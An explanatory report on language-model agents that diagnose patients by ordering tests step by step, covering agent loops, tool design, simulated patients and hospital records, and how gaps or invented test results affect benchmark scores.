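# AI agents that diagnose patients by ordering tests step by step: how they work, how they fail and how well they do

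## What is a diagnostic agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot given a finished case?

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. It starts from little more than a patient's complaint, chooses a question to ask or a test to order, reads the answer, and repeats this until it names a disease. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and which can therefore answer questions and summarise notes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model. But someone who pastes a finished case into a chatbot has already done the work-up (the questions, examinations and tests that lead to a diagnosis), whereas a diagnostic agent has to do it itself.

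### One patient, two tasks

A hypothetical 38-year-old woman has been short of breath for three days. A finished summary of her case might list her use of the contraceptive pill, a flight home from Singapore last week, a swollen left calf, a pulse of 112 and a clear chest X-ray. It might also include a high D-dimer (a blood marker that rises when the body is breaking down a clot) and a CT scan showing a blockage in an artery of the lung. Most medical students would diagnose a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and so would a chatbot. The summary makes this easy because whoever wrote it already knew which facts mattered, left out the hundreds that didn't, and included the scan that confirms the diagnosis.

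In the second task, the agent instead gets only the first line of the case, which says that a 38-year-old woman has been short of breath for three days. Asthma, pneumonia, anaemia, heart failure, a panic attack or a clot could all explain that. Doctors call such a list, ranked by likelihood, the differential diagnosis. The agent learns about the flight only if it asks about travel, and about the calf only if it asks about her legs. If it orders a chest X-ray first, the film comes back clear, which fits asthma about as well as it fits a clot. If the agent settles on asthma at this point, it never sees the finding that would have proved it wrong. This task, in which the agent has to ask for every further finding, is called sequential diagnosis.

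In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks built on finished case summaries risk overstating what a model can do. Such benchmarks cannot show whether a model stops too early (premature closure), sticks to its first idea despite later evidence (anchoring) or orders every available test. In their benchmark, an agent can ask questions in free text, order specific tests, or commit once to a final diagnosis.

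Some direct evidence points to a gap between the two tasks. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on two collections of medical exam questions and on 2,176 hospital admissions for diseases that come up in those questions. Llama3-70B, now an old model, scored a little over 60% on the exam questions and about 18% when it had to order the examinations itself. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which gave credit for a correct diagnosis only in proportion to the share of the recorded examinations that the model had ordered. The size of the drop therefore means less than its direction, which was the same across the models compared.

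### What a test result does to a probability

The rest of this report uses four terms from clinical statistics. The pre-test probability is how likely a patient is to have a disease before a test, and the post-test probability is how likely they are to have it given the result. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

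Suppose, in round numbers made up for the purpose, that 200 of every 1,000 women with this patient's story have a clot, a pre-test probability of 20%. Give the D-dimer test a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. It will flag 190 of the 200 women with clots, along with 480 of the 800 without. A woman with a positive result therefore has a post-test probability of 190 out of 670, or 28%, hardly more than before. A negative result moves things much further: 10 of the 330 women who get one have a clot, which is 3%. In general form, for a positive result:

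post-test probability = (sensitivity × pre-test) / [sensitivity × pre-test + (1 − specificity) × (1 − pre-test)]

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The starting probability matters as much as the test. For women whose pre-test probability is only 2%, a positive result on the same D-dimer raises it to about 3%. Few doctors would change their plan because of that, although a nervous one might order a CT scan, which involves radiation and an injection of contrast dye. Ordering the D-dimer for these women is a low-yield action, meaning that its likely results would barely change the diagnosis or the next decision.

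### How a language model comes to act

A language model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests written in an agreed format for other software to carry out. In the simplest set-up that Nori and colleagues tried, the model wrote the name of a test between two markers. The surrounding program extracted the order, obtained the result and added it to the text that the model read next. A model is called an agent when it chooses each call based on the previous results and decides when to stop, instead of being taken through a fixed checklist of tests.

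Most diagnostic agents use some version of a cycle from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose title joins "reason" and "act". The model first writes a thought, a line or two of reasoning about what it knows and what it still lacks. It then takes an action, which is a tool call, and receives an observation, which is the tool's output. In the paper's notation, an agent at step *t* has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, the record of all earlier observations and actions, and picks its next move from a set of actions *A*. *ReAct* enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible text. A thought is a move from *L*. It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context so that later moves can build on it. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations in one case is called the trajectory.

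The paper tested the loop on text games, online shopping and questions answerable from Wikipedia, not on medical tasks. The results were more mixed than the method's later popularity suggests. In a text game set in a household, the loop beat systems trained on far more examples by 34 percentage points, but on one set of Wikipedia questions it did slightly worse than plain reasoning without tools (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that invented facts accounted for 56% of those from plain reasoning and none of those from the loop. Reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action, made up 47% of the loop's failures, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. Both kinds of failure can also occur in a diagnostic work-up.

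Researchers also disagree about why the method worked. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), performance in the household game improved because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, and interleaving thoughts with actions had little to do with it. Even swapping in synonyms disrupted performance. This is a good reason not to treat the written thoughts as the source of an agent's skill. It is a weaker argument against the loop itself, because a model cannot reason about a blood result until somebody has run the test, so sequential diagnosis requires some alternation between ordering tests and reading results.

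### Sequential diagnosis before language models

Programs were running this cycle in the 1960s. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) describes one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its example, a doctor types in a single finding, a persistent cough. The program calculates the probability of each disease using Bayes' theorem, weighs the value of each possible test against its financial cost, discomfort and danger to the patient, and requests a chest X-ray. The doctor enters the result, and the cycle repeats until no remaining test is valuable enough to justify these drawbacks. Gorry also built a simulated patient, a routine that picked a disease at random and answered the program's requests accordingly.

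Gorry and the physician Octo Barnett then applied the method to heart defects present from birth. *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) reported this work, and *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented the method to a wider medical readership. Gorry's own studies suggested that choosing tests one by one could substantially reduce the number performed.

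The early programs depended on a table of numbers that someone had to supply for each field of medicine: the probability of every disease, the probability of every finding in every disease, the cost of every test, and the harm of mistaking any disease for any other. Gorry noted even then that few fields had such numbers. To keep the tables manageable, most early programs also assumed that findings were independent of one another once the disease was known, which is often false. In the 1970s, many researchers gave up on probability and turned to rules and scoring schemes of their own.

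The most thorough attempt to bring probability back was Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) described it in detail in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*. Their first version followed fixed rules, and it annoyed their expert by asking questions that could not distinguish between the diseases that were still possible. They later replaced a non-probabilistic scoring method with simple Bayesian arithmetic without telling the expert, who exclaimed after a few cases that the program had improved significantly. The mature version covered more than 60 diseases. A pathologist entered what the microscope showed, and the program returned a differential diagnosis with a probability for each disease. On request, it also recommended the most cost-effective feature to look at next.

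Heckerman and colleagues did not let the program recommend a diagnosis. If a patient has a 0.9 probability of glandular fever (mononucleosis) and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, whether to treat for cancer now or wait depends on how the patient feels about harsh treatment and the risk of dying. When the team changed those preferences in the program, the diagnosis it selected could change too, but its advice on what to examine next changed much less. Today's diagnostic agents do recommend a diagnosis, usually without any explicit statement of what the patient would prefer.

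Nori and colleagues say such systems didn't spread because getting detailed probabilities from experts took so much labour. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that an expert had to judge 13,736 probabilities for Pathfinder, and that building it took about 85 hours. Heckerman and Nathwani thought the effort well worth it, and on 53 test cases the program was at least as accurate as the expert behind it. By 1992, about 200 pathologists were using the commercial version. The work was manageable for one narrow field, but covering medicine as a whole is much harder because the hours multiply with every new field and patients often have several diseases at once. Pathfinder could assume one disease per lymph node, and without that assumption the number of probabilities grows exponentially.

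A language model doesn't need the hand-made table. It has learned loose associations between diseases and findings from text, and it can read an ordinary sentence where Pathfinder needed a choice from a menu. But it lacks the explicit arithmetic that anyone could inspect. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, point out that language models often depart from the answer probability theory would give, and they have tried to add the probability calculation back on top of the models.

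### Where the test cases come from

Nearly everything researchers know about diagnostic agents comes from replaying cases whose diagnosis is already on file, and two sources supply a large share of these cases. One is MIMIC-IV, a public archive of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, including measurements, orders, diagnoses, treatments and doctors' notes. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. Version 3.1 holds 546,028 hospital stays of 223,452 people from 2008 to 2022, according to Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* guide. These are real and often ordinary patients, but the archive contains only the tests their doctors ordered.

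The NEJM cases are teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which describes a patient over several pages and later reveals the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases, published from 2017 to 2025, into interactive exercises. In each exercise, a second language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what the agent asks for. The journal chooses cases that are hard and instructive, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy, so the cases cannot show how often an agent would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

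### How an agent can do harm

The most obvious harm is a missed disease. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of a patient with Hodgkin's disease whom the pathologist diagnoses with glandular fever. The cancer goes untreated, which is often fatal. In a work-up, the miss usually begins earlier, when a question isn't asked or a test isn't done. Zhou and colleagues penalized a model for missing examinations but not for unnecessary ones, because they judged that overlooking a critical examination can do far more harm than ordering a needless one.

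Unnecessary tests can harm patients. A biopsy can cause bleeding, contrast dye can injure the kidneys, and a false alarm can lead to more tests or to treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have, such as cancer therapy for someone with glandular fever. Over-testing is already common without AI. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite an estimate that 40 to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary. An agent that can order tests in seconds could easily make this worse.

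Delay is easy to overlook in a simulation, where every test result arrives immediately. In a hospital some tests take days, and a patient with a clot in her lungs may not be able to wait that long. An agent could order only sensible tests and still reach the right diagnosis too late. Nori and colleagues note that a practical agent would have to weigh factors such as waiting time, invasiveness and discomfort, which their benchmark represents only roughly, through price.

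An agent can also give a wrong answer confidently. Suppose it reports that the breathless woman has asthma, in a fluent paragraph that accounts for the clear X-ray and the fast pulse. It has missed the same clot as before, but now her doctor has a reason to stop looking. She would have been much safer if the agent had written "cause uncertain, clot not ruled out", even though that answer is no closer to the diagnosis.

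## What happens in each turn of the loop?

In a diagnostic agent, the language model writes the tool calls and an ordinary program carries them out. Engineers call this program, together with its instructions and tools, the harness, and much of an agent's reliability depends on it.

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) clearly illustrates the parts of the loop. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of MIRA on 574 emergency department cases from MIMIC-IV. The agent worked in a sandbox, a copy of a hospital record system where orders don't affect real patients.

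### Instructions and tools

Every run starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model rereads at each turn. Kather gives MIRA's prompt in full in the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. The prompt describes the model as a medical superintelligence and sets out a routine. The model starts with only one line about the patient, which gives the main symptom from the triage desk. It must first take a complete history, asking no more than two questions at a time. It then calls a tool named Plan, carries out every test that Plan suggests, calls Plan again, arranges treatment, and calls Plan once more before closing the case.

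The program also gives the model a description of each tool, with the fields to fill in and the values that each field accepts. MIRA has eleven tools:

| Tool | What the model supplies | Size of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| PatientHistory | A request for earlier records (pancreatic cancer cases only) | None |
| PhysicalExaminationRequest | A request for the examination findings | None |
| LabRequest | Names of blood tests | 246 |
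| UrineRequest | Names of urine tests | 28 |
| MicrobiologyRequest | Names of cultures and other tests for infection | 176 |
| RadiologyRequest | Type of imaging, body region, note to the radiologist | 16 types, 19 regions |
| MedicationRequest | Drug, dose, frequency, route | 33 routes; drug names in free text |
| ProcedureSearch | A description in free text | Returns up to 10 matches |
| ProcedureRequest | The exact name of a procedure | 85,257 |
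| Plan | A request for the next steps | None |
| Admission | A diagnosis, which ends the run | Free text |

Ferber and colleagues describe this as a choice among more than 85,000 options, almost all of which are procedures such as operations. The menus for the diagnostic work-up list 450 laboratory tests and 304 pairings of imaging type and body region, some of them absurd, such as a mammogram of the ankle.

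### The reasoning step

In the ReAct cycle, one model writes both the thoughts and the actions, while MIRA splits this work between two models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, talks to the patient and calls the tools. When it calls Plan, the program sends the whole conversation, the results so far and the tool descriptions to o1-preview, a model that works through intermediate steps before answering. o1-preview replies with a list of next steps with branches, such as using CT if ultrasound is unavailable. GPT-4o is instructed to follow this list strictly.

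The planner's prompt includes an instruction to give a comprehensive list of blood values, including those an emergency department would take on arrival. It also includes an instruction to choose the tools with the highest diagnostic accuracy, with the example that a chest CT is more accurate than a chest X-ray. An agent with these instructions will tend to order many blood tests and CT scans, so a study comparing two agents' ordering habits is partly comparing their prompts.

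A separate planner may not be necessary. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) rebuilt MIRA's loop around models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They removed Plan to leave more room for the conversation and test results, and let the model plan as it went. Their best local model still correctly diagnosed 90% of the cases in MIRA's set, excluding the pancreatic cancer patients. The models were newer than MIRA's, so this result does not measure how much Plan contributed to the original system.

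The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a more direct test on AMIE, Google's medical system. AMIE's specialised set-up greatly improved the performance of an older Gemini model but barely helped a newer one. Nobody has published the same comparison for MIRA. The Decoder expects the part of MIRA that connects a model to hospital software to remain useful, because a stronger model still needs a way to place orders.

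### From text to a hospital order

To order a scan, the agent writes the name of the tool, RadiologyRequest, and fills in the type of imaging, the body region and a note. The program turns this into a request in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging data between hospital systems, and sends it to a server that simulates the hospital's. The server returns the matching entry from the patient's MIMIC-IV data, and the program adds it to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues left FHIR out of their version and the agent still diagnosed well, so the standard probably matters more for connecting an agent to a real hospital than for the quality of its diagnoses.

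MIRA's program also prevents the model from ordering a test that does not exist. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it computes a probability *p*(*t*) for every token *t* in its vocabulary. While the model fills in a field that has a fixed menu, the program blocks every token that could not lead to an item on that menu. If *m*(*t*) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one, the model chooses from the adjusted probabilities

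*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) *m*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *p*(*u*) *m*(*u*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This technique, token masking, guarantees a valid order but not a sensible one. If the menu lacks the test that the model was about to name, the probability shifts to the tests it does contain, and the model may order a near neighbour instead of reporting that it found no match. Masking to a menu is also no help with free-text fields such as the name of a drug.

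Without a mask, a model can misspell a tool's name, leave out a field or write a sentence where a number belongs. Zhang and colleagues rejected some candidate models because they made malformed calls. A common remedy is to return an error message as the observation, so the model can correct itself on the next turn. The pseudocode below combines that remedy with MIRA's limit of 20 turns and an illustrative limit of three failed calls.

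```
history = [system prompt, tool descriptions, main symptom]
failed = 0

for turn = 1 to 20:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        add patient's answer to history
        continue with next turn

    for each call in reply:
        if call is malformed or not allowed:
            add error message to history
            failed = failed + 1
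            if failed = 3: stop and pass the case to a doctor
        else if call is Admission:
            return diagnosis
        else:
            result = run(call)
            add result to history

add "conclude the case now" to history
return model(history, Admission is the only tool allowed)
```

The inner loop handles turns in which the agent makes several calls. This saves turns, but if the agent orders a chest CT in the same turn as blood tests, it cannot use the blood results to decide whether to order the CT.

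Ferber and colleagues never needed the last two lines because MIRA always closed the case itself. Zhang and colleagues set a tighter limit of 10 turns. Forcing an answer at the limit is convenient for a benchmark, where every case needs a diagnosis to grade, but in a clinic it would be safer to hand the unfinished case to a doctor.

The final call also limits what the agent can report. MIRA's Admission tool has a single field for a short diagnosis, such as "Left sided pneumonia", and no field for a probability or for diseases that the agent has not ruled out. It also has no option to send the patient home, though the researchers added one in a separate experiment, with a field for the reasons. Zhang and colleagues require a written account of the reasoning with every diagnosis, which gives a reviewer more to check.

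### A pneumonia case, turn by turn

Ferber and colleagues published one pneumonia case as a worked example, shortening and slightly altering the data to protect privacy. The run starts with the history, which comes from a second language model playing the patient. This model uses the account of the illness that doctors recorded at the time and a list of the patient's usual medicines. It answers open questions in one to three sentences, in lay terms, and is told to ignore anything that happened later in the hospital stay.

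One of the patient model's rules could mislead an agent. If the doctor asks about a symptom that the written history does not mention, the simulated patient must deny having it. If nobody had recorded the breathless woman's swollen calf, for example, the simulated patient would deny any swelling, and the agent would have false evidence against a clot.

MIRA next requests the physical examination, and the tool returns the findings that the hospital's doctors had already recorded. The note on MIRA's later scan request lists the symptoms and signs it had gathered by then, which were cough, breathlessness, fever and reduced breath sounds on both sides. Pneumonia could explain all of these, but so could several other conditions.

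The laboratory request lists tests from haematocrit to D-dimer, and the reply gives each available value next to its normal range. The white cell count is 13.6 thousand per microlitre, above the upper limit of 10.0, and 77.9% of the white cells are neutrophils, above the upper limit of 71%. Both results support a bacterial infection but don't show where it is. Creatinine is slightly high at 1.4, so the kidneys may be filtering poorly, which affects drug doses. Three tests (albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer) come back as "N/A" because the record holds no result for them. The D-dimer request suggests that a clot was still a possibility at this point, and it remained one without the result.

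MIRA then requests a chest CT and asks the radiologist to look for pneumonia or other infiltrates. The report describes dense consolidation in the left upper lobe, meaning fluid or pus has replaced the air in that part of the lung. The scan shows no fluid around the lungs and no air leak. The lower parts of both lungs have partly collapsed, which may explain the reduced breath sounds on both sides.

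This is enough for MIRA to diagnose pneumonia and admit the patient. It prescribes the patient's usual medicines and two antibiotics, with doses and instructions. The diagnosis depends mostly on the scan, so it matters that the planner's instructions recommend a chest CT over an X-ray.

### Fixed menus and free text

MIRA picks its laboratory tests from a menu. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole emergency department shift and lets its agent write orders in doctors' shorthand, such as "CBC" for a complete blood count. The software then has to find each order in a catalogue of 6,888 items: 5,823 medications, 943 diagnostic tests and 122 procedures.

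It does so in three stages. It first looks the phrase up in a hand-made list of 464 abbreviations. If the phrase is not there, a second model converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the vectors for the catalogue items. The measure of closeness between a phrase **a** and an item **b** is their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

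which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software accepts the closest item as long as it scores above 0.3. Finally, it types the item's name into the simulator's search box and compares the spelling with the options that appear, to confirm that the item is available.

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient enough to let through many unusual phrasings, but it could also let through an item that is related to the order but wrong. The last stage wouldn't catch this mistake because it only confirms that the matched item exists in the simulator. For example, if the agent writes "CT chest, rule out clot" and the closest entry is a plain chest CT, the order would go through, even though a scan without contrast dye in the lung arteries can easily miss a clot.

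Yuan and colleagues found a related problem when they gave parts of the job to subagents, which are separate calls to the model with a narrower task. In one version, a subagent recommended orders in writing and the main agent placed them. In another, the subagent placed them itself. The second version scored 3.67 out of 5 for carrying out the critical actions in each case, against 3.41 for the first. They attribute the gap to the fact that the main agent had to paraphrase long recommendations, and the software sometimes failed to match the new wording to the catalogue.

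MIRA's procedure tools combine free-text search with ordering by exact name. The model describes a procedure in free text, the search returns up to ten candidates, and the model has to order one of them by its exact name. This adds a step but lets the model check the order before placing it. The same confirmation would make sense for any free-text order where a close but wrong match could harm the patient.

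The program can also check whether an order is possible yet. In the software underlying Asclepius, a patient must have a bed before the agent can order medication. The tools for discharging or admitting a patient first display everything the agent has ordered, which gives the agent a chance to notice an omission.

### What the tools return

Hospitals usually bundle blood tests into panels. One order for a complete blood count, for example, returns haemoglobin, white cells, platelets and other values. Ferber and colleagues left panels out to make the task harder, so MIRA receives a value only if it names that test, however abnormal the value is. The opposite design returns every laboratory result on file in reply to a single request. An agent is then less likely to miss an abnormal value, but the run no longer shows whether it can choose tests. The agent also has far more to read, since the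 average case in MIRA's benchmark contains about 36 different blood values.

The choice also affects comparisons with doctors. The doctors in the study ticked boxes on a screen, and the board-certified group requested 28% of the blood values on record, while MIRA requested 51%. Part of the gap may come from the interface, because ticking forty boxes is tedious for a doctor and a model can easily write out forty test names.

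For each test, MIRA receives only the earliest measurement from the first 24 hours, so that the patient appears as they were on arrival, before treatment. The agent therefore cannot follow a trend, because if it orders potassium twice, it gets the first value again. Heart attacks would be hard to diagnose under this rule, because doctors often measure a blood marker of heart damage repeatedly over several hours to see whether it is rising.

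The results also arrive immediately. In the simulator Yuan and colleagues used, however, most blood tests take between 15 minutes and about two hours of simulated time. The agent has to move the clock forward, remember which results are still due and look after other patients in the meantime. This is closer to real emergency work and gives the agent more chances to lose track.

MIRA receives imaging results as written reports. This is reasonable, since hospital doctors often rely on such reports too, but it means a radiologist has already done the hard work of finding and describing the abnormality. The researchers removed any mention of the diagnosis from the reports, but a phrase like "dense consolidation" still strongly suggests pneumonia. An agent that received the image would have to find the abnormality itself, so it could make new errors but could also notice something the radiologist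 missed. Kather suggests adding specialised image-reading models to MIRA as separate tools.

The radiologist wrote the stored report to answer the original doctor's question, so MIRA's note can't change how the radiologist performed the scan or what they looked for. In a real hospital, the note might lead the radiologist to choose a different scan.

### One long history or several short ones

The model has no memory between turns beyond the text that the program sends it. In the simplest design, the program sends everything each time, so the amount of reading grows quickly. If the prompt and tool descriptions take up *P* tokens and each turn adds *a* more, a run of *n* turns requires the model to read

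*nP* + *a* *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *P* = 3,000 and *a* = 500, which are made-up but plausible figures, 20 turns come to 155,000 tokens and 40 turns to 510,000. Doubling the length of the run more than triples the reading. Each model also has a maximum length of text that it can take in at once, its context window, and Zhang and colleagues had to reject some local models because theirs was too short.

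One solution is to replace older turns with a summary. This saves space, but a person or model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows the diagnosis. If asthma seems the most likely diagnosis when the program summarises the breathless woman's history, the summary may leave out the flight from Singapore. It is safer to keep the full record outside the conversation and give the agent tools to look things up again. The software Asclepius is built on has such tools for patient summaries, past orders and complete records.

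An agent can usually manage the full history of a single patient over 20 turns. Yuan and colleagues studied a much longer job, a six-hour shift in which the agent was the only doctor for twelve patients and four beds. Their baseline agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and kept all twelve patients in one context window. It was told to treat patients before discharging, admitting or transferring them, but the share it moved on with at most one treatment order rose from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two.

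Asclepius adds three things to this baseline. Subagents with their own short contexts decide which patient to see next, form the diagnosis and check for missing treatment. Asclepius also has a library of reference sheets on drugs, doses and procedures, which it loads only when relevant. Between shifts, another agent reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites the instructions. With all three, the share of patients moved on with little or no treatment rose only from 10% to 12% over the shift.

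The baseline's growing history may explain its decline, but the trial does not establish this. Adding the subagents alone cut the rise from 41 percentage points to 16, even though their prompts contained no new medical knowledge, which supports the explanation. But adding the reference library alone cut it to 18 points without splitting up the context. There is also more going on late in a shift, which could overload the agent too. The trial was small, with one run of each set-up on each of ten batches of patients, and a language model graded the results.

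The average diagnosis score was almost the same for the baseline (4.39 out of 5) and Asclepius (4.38). Asclepius did better at carrying out the necessary actions and at doing so on time. In one case, both systems correctly diagnosed atrial flutter, a fast abnormal heart rhythm, but the baseline never ordered a drug to slow the heart, and the patient got worse. The subagent that checks for missing treatment caught the omission.

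Rewriting the instructions helped less than the first results suggested. With the subagents and reference library already in place, the new instructions raised the overall score by only 0.02 points on the four batches the rewriting agent had never seen. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

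## What should the agent do when a result does not exist?

MIRA's D-dimer order in the pneumonia case came back as "N/A". This often happens to agents that work through old cases, because they can order tests that the patient's doctors never ordered.

A test with no recorded result may still have been a good one to order. Ferber and colleagues point out that several work-ups can lead to the same diagnosis, and that the recorded one partly reflects local circumstances, such as the available equipment and expertise. For example, one hospital might examine a painful abdomen with ultrasound and another with CT. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into practice cases for training agents. They note that such reports also document only some of the tests a doctor could reasonably order.

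Researchers usually remove the cases with the worst gaps. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the MIRA paper, physicians examined 600 cases and excluded 26 because the data were incomplete. Some were pneumonia patients whose chest X-rays were taken elsewhere and were missing from the Boston record. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Ketzer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,000 cases using filters that can require key evidence, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for a heart attack. Even after this filtering, agents order many tests that the patient never had.

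### Two conventions

The simplest convention is to tell the agent that the result is unavailable, as MIRA's tools do. In the benchmark by Schwethelm and colleagues, an agent that orders troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, may read that the lab cannot perform the test for this patient. MedAction's simulator gives equipment maintenance or a lack of specialised staff as the reason.

When a test result doesn't exist, the wording of the reply can tell the agent more than the designers intended. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes a simulator in which a patient who hasn't had a test replies that the nurse said it wasn't needed for their condition. This strongly hints that the agent is investigating the wrong condition.

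Microsoft's benchmark, SDBench, also answered "Not Available" at first when a result was missing. In pilot runs, Nori and colleagues found that doctors and models often requested details missing from the published cases. They concluded that this answer signalled which requests were off the expected path and discouraged other valid lines of reasoning. The gatekeeper now invents a finding that fits the rest of the case, and the agent can't distinguish it from a real one.

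Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some with real results and some with invented ones. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations of results, and telltale findings revealed too early. They flagged eight replies and, after discussion, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. The review is good evidence that the gatekeeper does not leak the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the invented values are realistic, because the patient never had the test and there is no true value to compare them with.

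Other developers have also chosen to invent missing results. *GraphDx* (2026) prompts a language model to give the result most consistent with the patient's condition. *ClinDEF* (2025) uses a similar prompt, but with a default answer of "normal" for tests unrelated to the disease.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) mixes the conventions. A missing laboratory result may come back as unavailable, but a language model wrote the findings of named studies in advance. Unlike inventing findings during the run, this gives every agent the same finding and lets a doctor review the whole set beforehand, which has only 132 entries. Two of them mark the study as "not indicated", which is another hint.

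### Invented results can be too tidy

A referee of the MIRA paper objected that "N/A" replies made the simulation unrealistic. The referee proposed a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a clinician would secretly play the hospital record system, adding delays and shortages and supplying results for tests the patient never had. The researchers replied that this would be a separate study, and they defended "N/A" as a safety measure. They argued that a second model could invent a result properly only if it accounted for the effects of the patient's other diseases and drugs, and one of their patients takes 26 drugs. Small errors in the invented results could spread through all the agent's later decisions. They also thought such a model would be extremely hard to check.

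Inventing missing results can go wrong even when each result looks plausible. Suppose a blood marker is raised in 80% of patients with a disease and in 10% of those without it, and 20% of patients have the disease. A raised marker increases the probability of disease to 67%, and a normal one lowers it to 5%. A generator that always picks the most typical result would report a raised marker for every patient with the disease and for nobody else, so this one test would settle the diagnosis. The agent would never encounter a case where a patient has the disease but a normal result, and such cases are easy to miss.

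Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found evidence of this in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They asked simulators to invent laboratory results that the Boston hospital had recorded, then compared the invented results with the real ones. One simulator was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model prompted to act like Microsoft's gatekeeper and given the patient's history and diagnosis. When the real result was normal but most people with the same disease had an abnormal one, this simulator invented the typical abnormal result 61% of the time.

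The invented results also contained less information overall. Zhu and colleagues trained statistical models on real records to recover the diagnosis, out of 50 categories, from a patient's laboratory results. If *p*<sub>real</sub> is the average probability that such a model gives to the true diagnosis when it reads real results, and *p*<sub>sim</sub> is the same average for invented ones, the share of the diagnostic signal that survives is

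(*p*<sub>sim</sub> − 1/50) / (*p*<sub>real</sub> − 1/50)

where 1/50 is the probability from blind guessing. Prompted gatekeepers kept between 16% and 62% of the signal, depending on the simulator and the statistical model. Simulators trained on real hospital records kept 70 to 84%. One of these was DiagGym, which comes from *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025).

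Invented results can raise an agent's score. In 175 cases of diseases that can usually be diagnosed from routine laboratory panels, an agent's top five diagnoses included the right one 8 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the invented results were more typical of each disease. The agent and the gatekeeper also ran on the same model, so the invented results may have matched the patterns the agent had learned for each disease.

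The 8-point gain comes from an exploratory analysis, with a 95% interval from 2 to 14 points. A test the researchers had planned in advance found no benefit from invented results, but its agent was weaker and barely used laboratory results. The study covered only open models and laboratory tests, so its figures don't directly apply to Microsoft's gatekeeper, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.

Hiding the diagnosis from the gatekeeper probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the same study, telling a simulator the diagnosis barely changed how strongly the simulated results pointed to that diagnosis (by at most 1.4 points). It would be more useful for the gatekeeper to mark each invented finding in a log that the agent can't see. Researchers could then check how many correct diagnoses depended on invented findings.

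### What a missing result gives away

The MIRA researchers also argued that "N/A" resembles real life, where a laboratory machine may be down or an ultrasound unavailable. This comparison is weaker than their point about checking, because the gaps in an archive depend on what the doctors suspected, while a machine breakdown is unrelated to the patient's disease.

Doctors who suspect pancreatitis nearly always measure lipase, an enzyme that rises in the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. In a made-up archive of 1,000 patients with abdominal pain, 200 have pancreatitis, so the pre-test probability is 20%. The archive holds a lipase value for 90% of the patients with pancreatitis and 40% of the others. Lipase is therefore missing for 20 of the 200 patients with pancreatitis and 480 of the other 800. If an agent orders lipase and gets "N/A", the patient is one of these 500, and the probability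 of pancreatitis falls from 20% to 4% even though no one measured lipase.

Statisticians call this informative missingness. If *p* is the pre-test probability, *r*<sub>1</sub> the share of patients with the disease who have a recorded result and *r*<sub>0</sub> the share of the others who do, then

P(disease | no result) = (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) *p* / [(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) *p* + (1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *p*)]

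The existence of a result is also evidence. A lipase value exists for 180 patients with pancreatitis and 320 without, so the probability of pancreatitis rises from 20% to 36% before the agent reads the value. If the analyser were broken for everyone, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> would be equal and the probability would stay at 20%.

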